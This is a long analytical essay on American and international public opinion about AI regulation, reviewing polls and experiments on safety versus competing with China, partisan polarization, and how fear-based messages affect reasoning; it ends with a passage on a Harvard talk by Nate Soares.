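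In another question from the same poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The cautious option assumed that the United States was ahead, so choosing it did not mean giving up the lead. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) describes a poll in which people chose between protecting Americans from AI harms and beating China. Among both Trump and Biden voters, 48% chose protection, far below 75%.

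### Most Americans also want to lead

RAND, an American research organization, asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% gave a rating of 6 or higher and 37% gave a 10. RAND calls this a "resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win.

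In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026 called US leadership extremely or very important, well below RAND's 72%. Adding the 34% who called it somewhat important brings the total to 77%, close to RAND's figure. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore depends on whether "somewhat important" counts as important.

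The answers a survey offers also affect its results. In May 2026, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about "winning the AI race" and included the option that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. A quarter chose that option, and half called winning very or somewhat important, according to the detailed results in American Compass' *AI and China Survey* (2026). The report's summary puts the share who called winning important at 54%.

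The best evidence that people can value both safety and leadership comes from a single Gallup survey, which Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. In it, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant reducing those rules. Since 79% and 80% add up to 159%, at least 59% of respondents must have both considered the lead important and wanted to maintain the rules.

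These answers are consistent, because a question about importance doesn't measure what someone would give up. A parent may think it very important to arrive on time and still refuse to drive without seat belts. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents likewise often supported both military investment and cooperation with China.

People may also doubt that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead, because they think that tested products sell better or that an accident would set American companies back further than a rule would. Others may think there is no lead to lose. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, and only 12% thought the United States was. A forced choice can't distinguish a person who would sacrifice the lead from one who thinks the rules wouldn't affect it.

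### Does the wording tilt the choice?

Pollsters can make caution more or less appealing by changing what people must give up for it. Of these polls, a POLITICO question from May 2026, reported in *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), comes closest to presenting a definite loss. Respondents chose between safe, well-regulated AI "even if that means China develops faster" and beating China with fewer safeguards. The published figures are for two groups of Trump voters, those who identify with his MAGA movement and those who don't.

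| Poll | Stated cost of caution | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, all voters | None | 80% | 19% |
| Vigers and Lall for Gallup, all adults | AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% |
| Change Research, March 2025, all voters | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% |
| Swartz for Change Research, April 2026, all voters | Potentially ceding the lead | Majority | — |
| POLITICO, non-MAGA Trump voters | China develops faster | 54% | — |
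| POLITICO, MAGA Trump voters | China develops faster | 42% | 42% |

Support for caution seems to fall as the stated consequences become more serious. But the Gallup and March 2025 Change Research results differ by 18 points, even though the questions described almost the same consequence. Gallup asked about maintaining rules and mentioned data security, while Change Research asked about "strict" rules. The figures in the last two rows may also be lower because they cover only Trump voters.

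The phrase "potentially ceding" lets respondents hope the loss won't happen. "China develops faster" is more definite, but China could develop faster and still be behind. None of these questions describes a specific threat to Americans, such as China being first to build an AI that could shut down American power stations. A question that did might reduce support for safety rules, or increase it by reminding people how dangerous the technology is.

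*AI Toplines* (2026) publishes every question from the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. When a question included opponents' argument that international agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions", 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it. When another question gave only slower innovation and too much government control as objections, 71% supported mandatory safety tests and 13% opposed them. The same people answered both questions, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. But cooperation with foreign governments may be less popular than testing, whatever the objection.

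The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that support for federal oversight persists across eight framings, ranging from 59% to 78%. Those framings describe different policies, so they don't isolate the effect of wording. The institute also says that its central questions included the counterargument. But the question that produced the 78% figure gives no argument against safety requirements. It offered a choice between those requirements and no regulation, which 8% chose. If voters answered in the printed order, they had also just responded to a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI.

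In the same survey, support for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative. The ban got 63% when the alternative was no regulation but 21% when it was required safety measures, even though the two descriptions of the ban were almost the same. Polls that asked people to choose between safety and developing AI as fast as possible may likewise have found a dislike of recklessness, because they didn't offer moderate rules that would preserve the lead.

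Voters seem to like an advantage over rivals more when it comes from controlling AI than when it comes from leaving companies alone. When the AI Policy Institute introduced a choice by mentioning leaders who want to "stay ahead of foreign competitors", 19% chose to focus on helping companies develop AI quickly, and 69% chose safety review. But 71% chose keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining a "strategic advantage" when the alternative was giving developers freedom to innovate.

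### Who has a stake in the answer?

The AI Policy Institute benefits from results that favor caution. American Compass, which commissioned the YouGov survey, campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers, commissioned the poll reported in Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. In that poll, more people supported AI guardrails than believed American leadership over China in technology is important. The poll compared how many people held each view, though the headline could suggest that they had chosen between the two.

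TechNet, a technology industry group, reported in *New poll* that 76% of voters preferred a single national policy on AI development. In its questions, TechNet called the alternative a "patchwork" of state laws, a word that makes state regulation sound messy before respondents have considered what the laws do.

A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has a stake in the result. The Fox News poll, from a news organization with no obvious interest in stricter AI rules, found at least as much support for caution as most of the institute's polls did. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. It had more reason to want the public to favor speed, so the 80% support for safety rules is harder to dismiss as the result the sponsor wanted.

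### An experiment in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, reports a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. A conjoint randomly varies the features of the proposals people choose between, so researchers can measure how much a feature matters by comparing how often people choose proposals with and without it.

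Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. Each proposal's goal was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally.

| Effect on the chance of choosing a proposal, percentage points | All seven countries | United States | China |
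|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +12.5 | +16.8 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| International instead of national | +2.9 | +0.4 (not significant) | −4.0 |

The average gives each country about the same weight. Weighted by population, the effect of safety would be only about 5 points, because the preference for safety was weak in both India and China. People in the two countries leading the supposed race also don't share the average preference for international rules. That fits a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), in which 51% of American voters wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted to act independently.

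The RAND survey results are somewhat different. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report whom 2,000 respondents would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but multinational and public-private partnerships ranked above the US government and private firms. People more concerned about China leading in AI leaned toward the US government or private firms. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because trusting a multinational body to run AI systems isn't the same as wanting international rules.

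The conjoint experiment is stronger evidence about priorities than a single poll question. Lundgren and Tallberg described the options in short, parallel phrases and introduced each topic with both benefits and risks. They also varied the three features randomly, so the effect of each can be measured separately. If a poll offers "international safety rules", researchers can't tell whether people like the safety or the cooperation.

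The safety preference is smaller than the polls suggest. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice couldn't reveal a preference between safety and innovation. The overall effect of 16.8 points implies a gap of about 29 points in the remaining 57% (16.8/0.57), so Americans chose safety about 65% of the time in those pairs. Fox News and Gallup polls both found 80%. Inattention probably explains little of the difference, since results changed only slightly when the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check. The polls' wording may have made speed sound less responsible than "technological innovation" does.

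But no proposal in the conjoint mentioned China, a lead or any downside of safety, so people could choose safety without accepting a loss. The introduction to the warfare questions mentioned battlefield advantages and arms races, but everyone read it, so the study can't show whether it changed their choices. A fourth feature, such as whether the United States would stay ahead of China, would have let the researchers compare how much Americans value safety with how much they value the lead.

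One of the study's secondary results bears on the race. Across the seven countries, people's preference for safety was about the same whether the rules were national or international. Someone afraid of falling behind should prefer international rules, since they bind other countries too. This is only indirect evidence, because "international" didn't necessarily mean that a rival had agreed to the rules, and the published test doesn't separate Americans from everyone else.

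## Do urgent messages divide people along party lines?

In the United States, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want stricter AI rules, though most people in both parties want them. A message polarizes people only if it widens a gap like this one, and a poll alone can't show whether it does.

### How far apart are the parties?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that in a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The center surveyed mostly the same people again in June and July, and the figures rose to 80% and 58%, according to its topline report. The gap between the parties was 24 points in the first survey, though ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* described it as "almost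 nothing". It was 22 points in the second, with a margin of error of about 7.

Few people in either party wanted less regulation. In the second survey, 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said the government had done too much. The parties differed because 31% of Republicans, but 12% of Democrats, thought it had done about the right amount. Some of those Republicans may have been defending President Trump's government as much as expressing a view about AI.

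Another poll shows that the partisan gap can be much wider when a question mentions Trump. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation. Among the same respondents, 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy.

People in the two parties are also about equally worried about AI itself. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025, in which almost the same share of each party put AI in the top two categories of risk to society. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) gives the party breakdown of the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, which found small gaps between the parties even on specific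 rules. The institute campaigns for caution, and its preference could have raised overall support for safety rules in the poll, but that would not necessarily make the parties agree so closely.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg, June–July 2026) | 41% | 36% | 5 |
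| AI is very or extremely risky for society (Eom and colleagues) | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| The industry needs guardrails (Cawley) | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Companies must test AI for safety before release (Cawley) | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 40% | 36 |

The gap seems to depend more on what people think of the government than on how dangerous they think AI is. Eom and colleagues found the same pattern in support for research funding. Democrats supported federal funding of AI research about as much as industry funding (54% and 57%), while Republicans supported federal funding less than industry funding (45% and 53%). Millman (2026) reports in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* that distrust of large technology companies also crosses party lines.

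Public opinion can change a great deal without becoming more polarized. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The gap between the parties narrowed slightly, from 18 to 15 points. These figures don't show which messages, if any, were responsible. Both surveys also came before Jacob Coxon's post and the arguments between party leaders that followed it in September.

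### An experiment in three countries

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages about AI in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy from 10 October to 4 November 2024. The messages were about jobs, so the results are only indirect evidence about warnings of extinction or of a race with China.

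The control group of 3,304 people read no message. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, dismissed "misplaced fears" and promised policies to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
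- The balanced statement called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised to do both things.

Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, but they could reread it. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, gave two reasons, and chose from a list of policies. They also saw three petitions that made the same arguments as the statements, and said which one, if any, they would sign on Change.org.

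In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of the petitions. The table shows how each statement changed those shares.

| Change from the control group, percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

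Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces engagement. The optimistic and balanced statements did, but the pessimistic one, which most resembles an urgent warning, did not. It is not very surprising that people were less willing to sign a petition after reading an optimistic statement. That statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, while the balanced statement mainly reduced support for the optimistic one.

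The demand for intervention was also rather vague. The pessimistic statement did the most to persuade people that politicians should act, but support for regulation, redistribution and education rose by similar, small amounts after all three statements, including the optimistic one. People may have been reacting to a politician's promise of action rather than to the particular danger.

### Did the statements polarize anyone?

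Before showing the statements, the researchers asked people an open question about what AI and automation were doing to jobs, and used a language model to sort the answers into optimistic, pessimistic, balanced and "don't know". The statements mostly moved people away from their prior views. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, while the other two raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists.

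If people accepted only messages they already agreed with, the opposite would have happened. But the yes-or-no questions may explain some of this result. A pessimist who already wanted politicians to intervene, and already gave job losses as a reason, had no further way to show agreement with a pessimistic statement, even if reading it made them more worried or more determined.

Battiston and colleagues also say that the statements reduced polarization, by which they mean how evenly people split between the optimistic and pessimistic petitions. Their index multiplies the share of people who choose one petition by the share who choose the other, then multiplies the result by four, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when half choose each. The index doesn't measure the gap between parties, because it would be 1 if every Democrat chose the pessimistic petition and an equal number of Republicans all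 chose the optimistic one, but also if both parties split evenly. On this measure, only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced polarization (by 0.037 and 0.095), while the pessimistic statement slightly increased it (by 0.013).

The effects did not differ significantly between people on the left, in the center and on the right. This is the result closest to party polarization, and it makes a very large difference unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. If a third of the respondents were on the left and a third on the right, the margin of error on the difference between their reactions to the pessimistic statement would be about 6 points, nearly as large as the statement's average effect.

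The politician in the statements also had no name and no party. Outside a survey, a voter who hears that AI will destroy jobs usually knows whether the speaker is a Democrat or a Republican, and that may be what divides people. The experiment shows how people react to the argument without that information.

### Promised signatures and real ones

Across all four groups, about 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% (320 people) did, or roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. Of the 320, just over half signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

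The gap between 43% and 3% is a good reason not to treat stated willingness as action. It may overstate people's insincerity, though, because the polling company allowed the link to appear only at the end of the survey. In Social Change Lab's British trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition. Signing on Change.org also meant leaving an anonymous survey for a public website. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that people wouldn't worry about standing out.

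Battiston and colleagues could not link the signatures to the statements people had read. The drops of 3 and 3.5 points therefore reflect only what people said they would do, and nobody knows whether any of the statements changed the number of real signatures.

About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again. The groups no longer differed detectably in how much they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred. If the four groups kept their original proportions, the margin of error for the pessimistic statement's effect would be about 5 points. So the original 6.7-point effect probably shrank, but a few points of it could have remained. Between the surveys, Donald Trump had won the presidential election and the German government had collapsed, which gave people many other political messages to consider.

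### Does a foreign threat bring the parties together?

A race frame might reduce polarization because it gives Democrats and Republicans a common opponent. The political scientist Rachel Myrick tested whether external threats in general have this effect in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021). A threat could unite people by giving politicians of both parties the same information about an adversary, so that they reach the same conclusion, or by making people think of themselves as Americans first and party supporters second.

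Myrick looked for the first effect in speeches to Congress and for the second in opinion polls, then tested both in a survey experiment that emphasized a security threat from China. The results gave little support to the idea that threats unite people. Myrick concluded that people's responses to a foreign threat depend on the domestic politics of the time. Two parties that are already fighting can also fight over the threat, for example by blaming each other for weakness.

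Neither Myrick's experiment nor Yeung and Xu's 2025 test of real warnings about China's rise was about AI. A race frame could bring the parties together on whether to stay ahead of China and still divide them on whether safety rules are worth the risk of falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead in a September POLITICO poll, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard 2026). The article's title attributes the division to fear of China, but a single poll can't establish the cause. Republicans might have been more reluctant to accept regulation even without a rival, and cited China because it was the most respectable reason.

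A University of Maryland survey that raised the danger of foreign rivals found no party split afterward. The university asked Americans about an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Respondents first evaluated arguments for and against the treaty, including one that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who use such weapons anyway. Then 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported the treaty. The survey had no comparison group that hadn't heard the arguments, so the rivalry argument may have moved both parties equally, or neither. Overall support was 74%, down from 81% in 2024.

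Researchers at the same university are surveying 11 states and 28 congressional districts where elections are close. The first release, the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), reports broad agreement between Democrats and Republicans that the federal government should play an active role in regulating AI. This makes it less likely that the national figures hide sharp divisions in these competitive areas, where parties have the most to gain from exploiting them.

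### Does the messenger matter more than the message?

People often judge a policy by who supports it. In a 2019 experiment by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, Republicans became more likely to support a policy after learning that Trump supported it, whether the policy was conservative or liberal. Trump had taken both sides on many issues, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either position to him. If people judge AI issues the same way, the effect of a warning on Republicans may depend heavily on what Trump says about it.

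Evidence from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American research group, seems relevant to this question. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed with quotations from five public figures. Respondents did not see the speakers' names, so the results show which statements they agreed with, not what they thought of the speakers.

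| Speaker (hidden from respondents) | Main point of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | Cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
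| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The quotations differ in topic, length and tone, so the ranking can't show exactly what people liked about them. It is much easier to agree that engineers should be moral than that AI is undermining America. A test of the messengers would show everyone the same quotation, with a randomly chosen name or none. Hawley, a Republican, sounds like a left-wing critic of big business in his quotation, so the most interesting result would be how many fewer Democrats agreed when they saw his name. The Engagious dial tests, in which AI executives' warnings persuaded liberals more than they persuaded conservatives, didn't vary the speaker either.

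In another experiment, Toscano and Stone told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harming children, limiting the states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. They assigned the party and the position at random, and asked respondents whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

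Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who would limit state regulation, while those in the six states with larger samples were more negative. This suggests a Republican politician could support strict AI rules without losing the party's voters, at least when the rules protect children.

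Toscano and Stone advise treating people's claims about changing their vote with caution. Someone who says that a position makes them "more likely" to support a candidate may have intended to vote for that candidate anyway. The experiment measures how a position affects opinions of a candidate, whereas polarization by party cue occurs when a candidate's party changes opinions of the position. To measure this polarization, researchers would have to ask people their opinion of the liability law itself after telling them that Democrats, Republicans or neither had proposed it.

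Voters may not yet have a clear party cue to follow on AI. On 15 September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. The polls may have asked different questions, but such different results would be unlikely on abortion or gun control, where most people know which party stands for what. Both parties also have a reason to compete for the same position, since 71% in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails.

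### The case that division is coming

Some researchers expect this agreement to break down. In November 2023, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who wins and who loses from AI. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, since accepted by *Public Opinion Quarterly*, they argue that politicians can easily exploit the divisions they found.

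The researchers asked people whether AI would help workers or replace them, and how it would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes the four groups they found. "Complementers" think AI will enhance what workers can do, "substituters" think it will replace them, "skeptics" doubt that it will have the promised effects, and "uncertains" don't know.

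These beliefs predicted policy preferences and votes. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt, for example by paying for retraining (summarized in Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). A politician who wanted to make AI a party issue would already have voters to appeal to.

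Substituters were more likely to support heavy AI regulation, automation taxes and restrictions on immigration. In the United States, AI regulation and automation taxes appeal more to the left, and immigration restrictions more to the right. To win their votes, a party would have to give up part of its usual program or persuade them to give up part of theirs, which may be partly why neither party has claimed them.

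Borwein and colleagues did not randomly assign beliefs, so their results don't show that believing AI will destroy jobs changes anyone's vote. People may instead take their view of AI from the party they already support. In that case, a warning about jobs will have little effect until party leaders repeat or reject it, whereas it could move voters between parties if beliefs about AI do influence votes.

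Democrats and Republicans may be starting to diverge in their beliefs about AI and jobs. *The Politics of AI* reports no detectable difference through 2025 in how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs to AI, but a 4.2-point gap by the first quarter of 2026. This gap persists after accounting for education and occupation, which explain most of the difference in how much the two parties use AI. The gap is small, however, and one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

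### What divided state legislators

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), looked at how AI became a party issue among politicians. To follow up on Schiff and Schiff's email experiment, they surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Only about 2% of those invited took part, though the sample resembled state legislators as a whole except for having more Republicans.

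Democrats and Republicans agreed more about AI's risks than about how to govern it. Asked to choose between two views, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than easy to address. But 67% of Democrats chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. The public shows a similar pattern in 2026, with small partisan gaps on AI's dangers and larger ones on the government's role.

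Jacobson and colleagues also studied the debates over AI laws in three states:

| Law | Central issue in the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: risk scores for releasing defendants before trial | Transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of job interview videos | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the 2019 law | Reporting applicants' race to the state | Some Republicans opposed |
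| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition by police and schools | Several risks, including racial bias | Some Republican support |

The Idaho case is an example of reframing. The bill's Republican sponsor and its supporters first argued that risk scores could be racially biased. When opponents denied this, supporters began to stress that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. They dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Legislators could support defendants' right to inspect the software even if they disagreed about race.

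But the new frame doesn't fully explain the bill's success, because the bill also became weaker. The bail bond industry, a powerful lobby, supported it because risk scores threatened its business, and the head of its trade association helped draft the law. In Colorado, the insurance industry fought the 2021 bill, whereas academics dominated the hearings on facial recognition a year later.

Jacobson and colleagues think the chance of agreement is shrinking as lobbying becomes better organized and legislators move from vague principles to strict rules. Their evidence ends in 2022, before most voters had used a chatbot, and covers only laws that passed. The 2026 polls suggest that stricter rules haven't divided the public so far, since Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to support mandatory safety tests, a fairly strict rule.

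If Jacobson and colleagues are right about what divides legislators, a warning of extinction should be less divisive than a warning about racial bias, because neither party owns the issue of extinction. Legislators would start to divide over the remedy, such as a new federal agency. Framing AI as a race carries a different risk because it makes AI a matter of national defense, where the legislators were already far apart. In the survey, 65% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits.

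## Do urgent messages make people think less carefully?

Fear could make people think less carefully about AI if it leads them to accept the first remedy they hear, much as voters can skip thinking about the issue by adopting their party's position. To tell whether this happens, researchers have to observe how people reach their opinions, because a careful person and a panicking one may both want strict rules.

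### What would count as evidence?

A message that makes people think less carefully would lead them to list fewer arguments, look for less information or avoid opposing views. It could also make them pay less attention to costs, so that their support for a policy hardly changes when researchers describe it as more expensive.

A change in attention to costs is the hardest of these to interpret. Suppose that 60% of a control group would support a pause in AI development costing each household $100 a year and 40% would support one costing $1,000, compared with 66% and 63% of people who read an extinction-risk appeal. The appeal has made people much less sensitive to cost. But someone who now believes that AI will probably kill everyone has good reason not to worry about an extra $900 a year, so the result could come from panic or from sound reasoning.

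Psychologists have a test that partly avoids this problem. After showing people a message, they give some of them strong arguments for a policy and others weak ones. Strong arguments persuade careful thinkers much more than weak ones do, but the difference is small among people who aren't thinking hard. If frightened readers accepted weak arguments for a pause as readily as strong ones, that would suggest they weren't thinking carefully, whatever they believed about extinction.

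No published experiment seems to have tested whether an extinction-risk appeal or a race frame changes any of these behaviors. Roniger measured whether people intended to read about AI's risks, not what they read. Battiston and colleagues asked everyone for two reasons, so their design couldn't show whether a message reduced the number of reasons people could think of. In a study of AI health advice, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people wrote short reflections after reading cards about the risks. Researchers could count the arguments in such reflections, but the risks of trusting a chatbot about one's health are very different from the risk of extinction.

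It is hard to tell from ordinary policy ratings how carefully people thought. For example, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents who backed both military investment and cooperation with China may have weighed the two policies and found them compatible, or they may not have noticed any tension between them.

### Does fear narrow attention or start a search?

Political psychology offers two opposed predictions. According to one, a threat narrows attention and makes people favor quick, forceful action. In a classic 1987 experiment on whether threats narrow attention, Giora Keinan had 101 students solve multiple-choice problems on a computer, some of them under the threat of electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to answer before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically, although they had no time limit. But a shock could have come at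 any moment during the task, which makes it a much more immediate threat than a warning about what could happen by the end of the decade.

Affective intelligence theory, which George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out in 2000, predicts the opposite. They argue that people mostly rely on political habits such as party loyalty, but that anxiety makes them stop and look for information. On this account, a frightening message about AI should make people think more carefully.

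The main experiment on what anxious people look for was about immigration. In *Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information*, the political scientists Shana Gadarian and Bethany Albertson made some participants anxious about immigration, then let everyone browse a website that imitated an online news source. The site had threatening and unthreatening stories about immigration, and stories on other subjects. Anxious participants tended to read, remember and agree with the threatening stories.

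Albertson and Gadarian, in *Anxious Politics*, extend the argument to public health, terrorism and climate change. They find that anxiety leads people to learn, but also to prioritize threatening information and support policies that promise protection. It can also increase trust in the government during a crisis, which they think leaves people open to manipulation.

If people respond to AI the same way, someone frightened by Jacob Coxon's post might read three more articles that evening, all about how AI could kill everyone. A researcher who counted articles would conclude that the post had encouraged careful thought, but one who recorded only whether the person opened an opposing article might conclude that the post had discouraged it.

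The wider evidence supports neither prediction strongly. Funck and Lau, in *A Meta‐Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search*, pooled earlier research and found a weak but reliable link between anxiety and searching for information when people reported their own searching, but the link disappeared when researchers measured it objectively. Roniger also relied on self-reports. Funck and Lau found little reliable evidence that emotions make voters rely more on either mental shortcuts or evidence.

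Anxiety could still bias which stories people choose, even though it wasn't linked to how much they searched. If anxious people read two more threatening stories and two fewer reassuring ones, the total stays the same.

The second part of the narrowing prediction, that threat favors forceful action, depends on which emotion the threat produces. Leonie Huddy and colleagues surveyed 1,549 Americans in the months after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Support for military action tended to be higher among people who thought another attack was likely and lower among those who felt anxious. In the same period, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues randomly assigned 973 Americans to be reminded of what made them angry or afraid about the attacks. Anger made people more optimistic about the risks and more supportive of deporting foreigners without valid visas than fear did.

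A race frame involves an opponent, so it may make people angrier than a warning about a machine that nobody can control. That anger could lead them to support forceful policies even if they are not anxious. This is a guess, because the arms-race experiment did not measure readers' emotions.

How researchers create anxiety also matters. *Did that scare you*, a methods article by Albertson and Gadarian, explains that people across party and racial lines become anxious when they list their own worries about immigration, but the effect of threatening campaign advertisements depends on the viewer's race and party. An appeal about AI is closer to an advertisement than to such a list. Studies that ask people to list their worries may therefore overstate what a campaigner can do, particularly with an audience that distrusts the campaigner's side.

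### What happens when people hear both sides?

Most of the experiments on AI messages compare people who read one message with people who read none. In a public debate, people also hear opponents reply, for example, that a warning about extinction is science fiction or that China will not slow down. An argument that raises support for a rule by 6 points when nobody contradicts it may raise support by much less when somebody does.

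In a 2004 study, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. People who heard only one argument, either about free speech or about the risk of violence, tended to follow it. Those who heard both tended to choose the side that matched their existing values.

Three years later, Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how competing arguments affected people's opinions of a proposal to limit urban growth. They used some arguments that people in an earlier test had rated strong, such as preserving open space, and others rated weak. Two strong opposing arguments roughly cancelled out. A weak argument had little effect, and could even push people away from the position it supported when they saw it next to a strong one. Chong and Druckman think seeing competing arguments makes people consider more carefully whether an argument is any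 good.

Conversation can also weaken framing effects. Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people articles on campaign finance that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests, then had some of them discuss the issue in small groups. The framing effect persisted in groups where everyone had read the same version, but disappeared in groups that included readers of both.

There is little evidence on how competing frames affect views of AI. In the Delaware experiment, people who read both the warning and the hopeful sentence supported AI about as much as people who read neither. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement raised demand for political intervention less than their pessimistic one did. But in both studies a single source, either a neutral text or a politician, presented both sides. A reader of Coxon's post is more likely to see an angry reply from someone with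 a party label.

Testing a message on its own is still useful if most people will hear only that message, as they may when an algorithm chooses their news. Campaigners who expect a reply need to know how well the message works when people also hear the reply.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute conversation and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be safer because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

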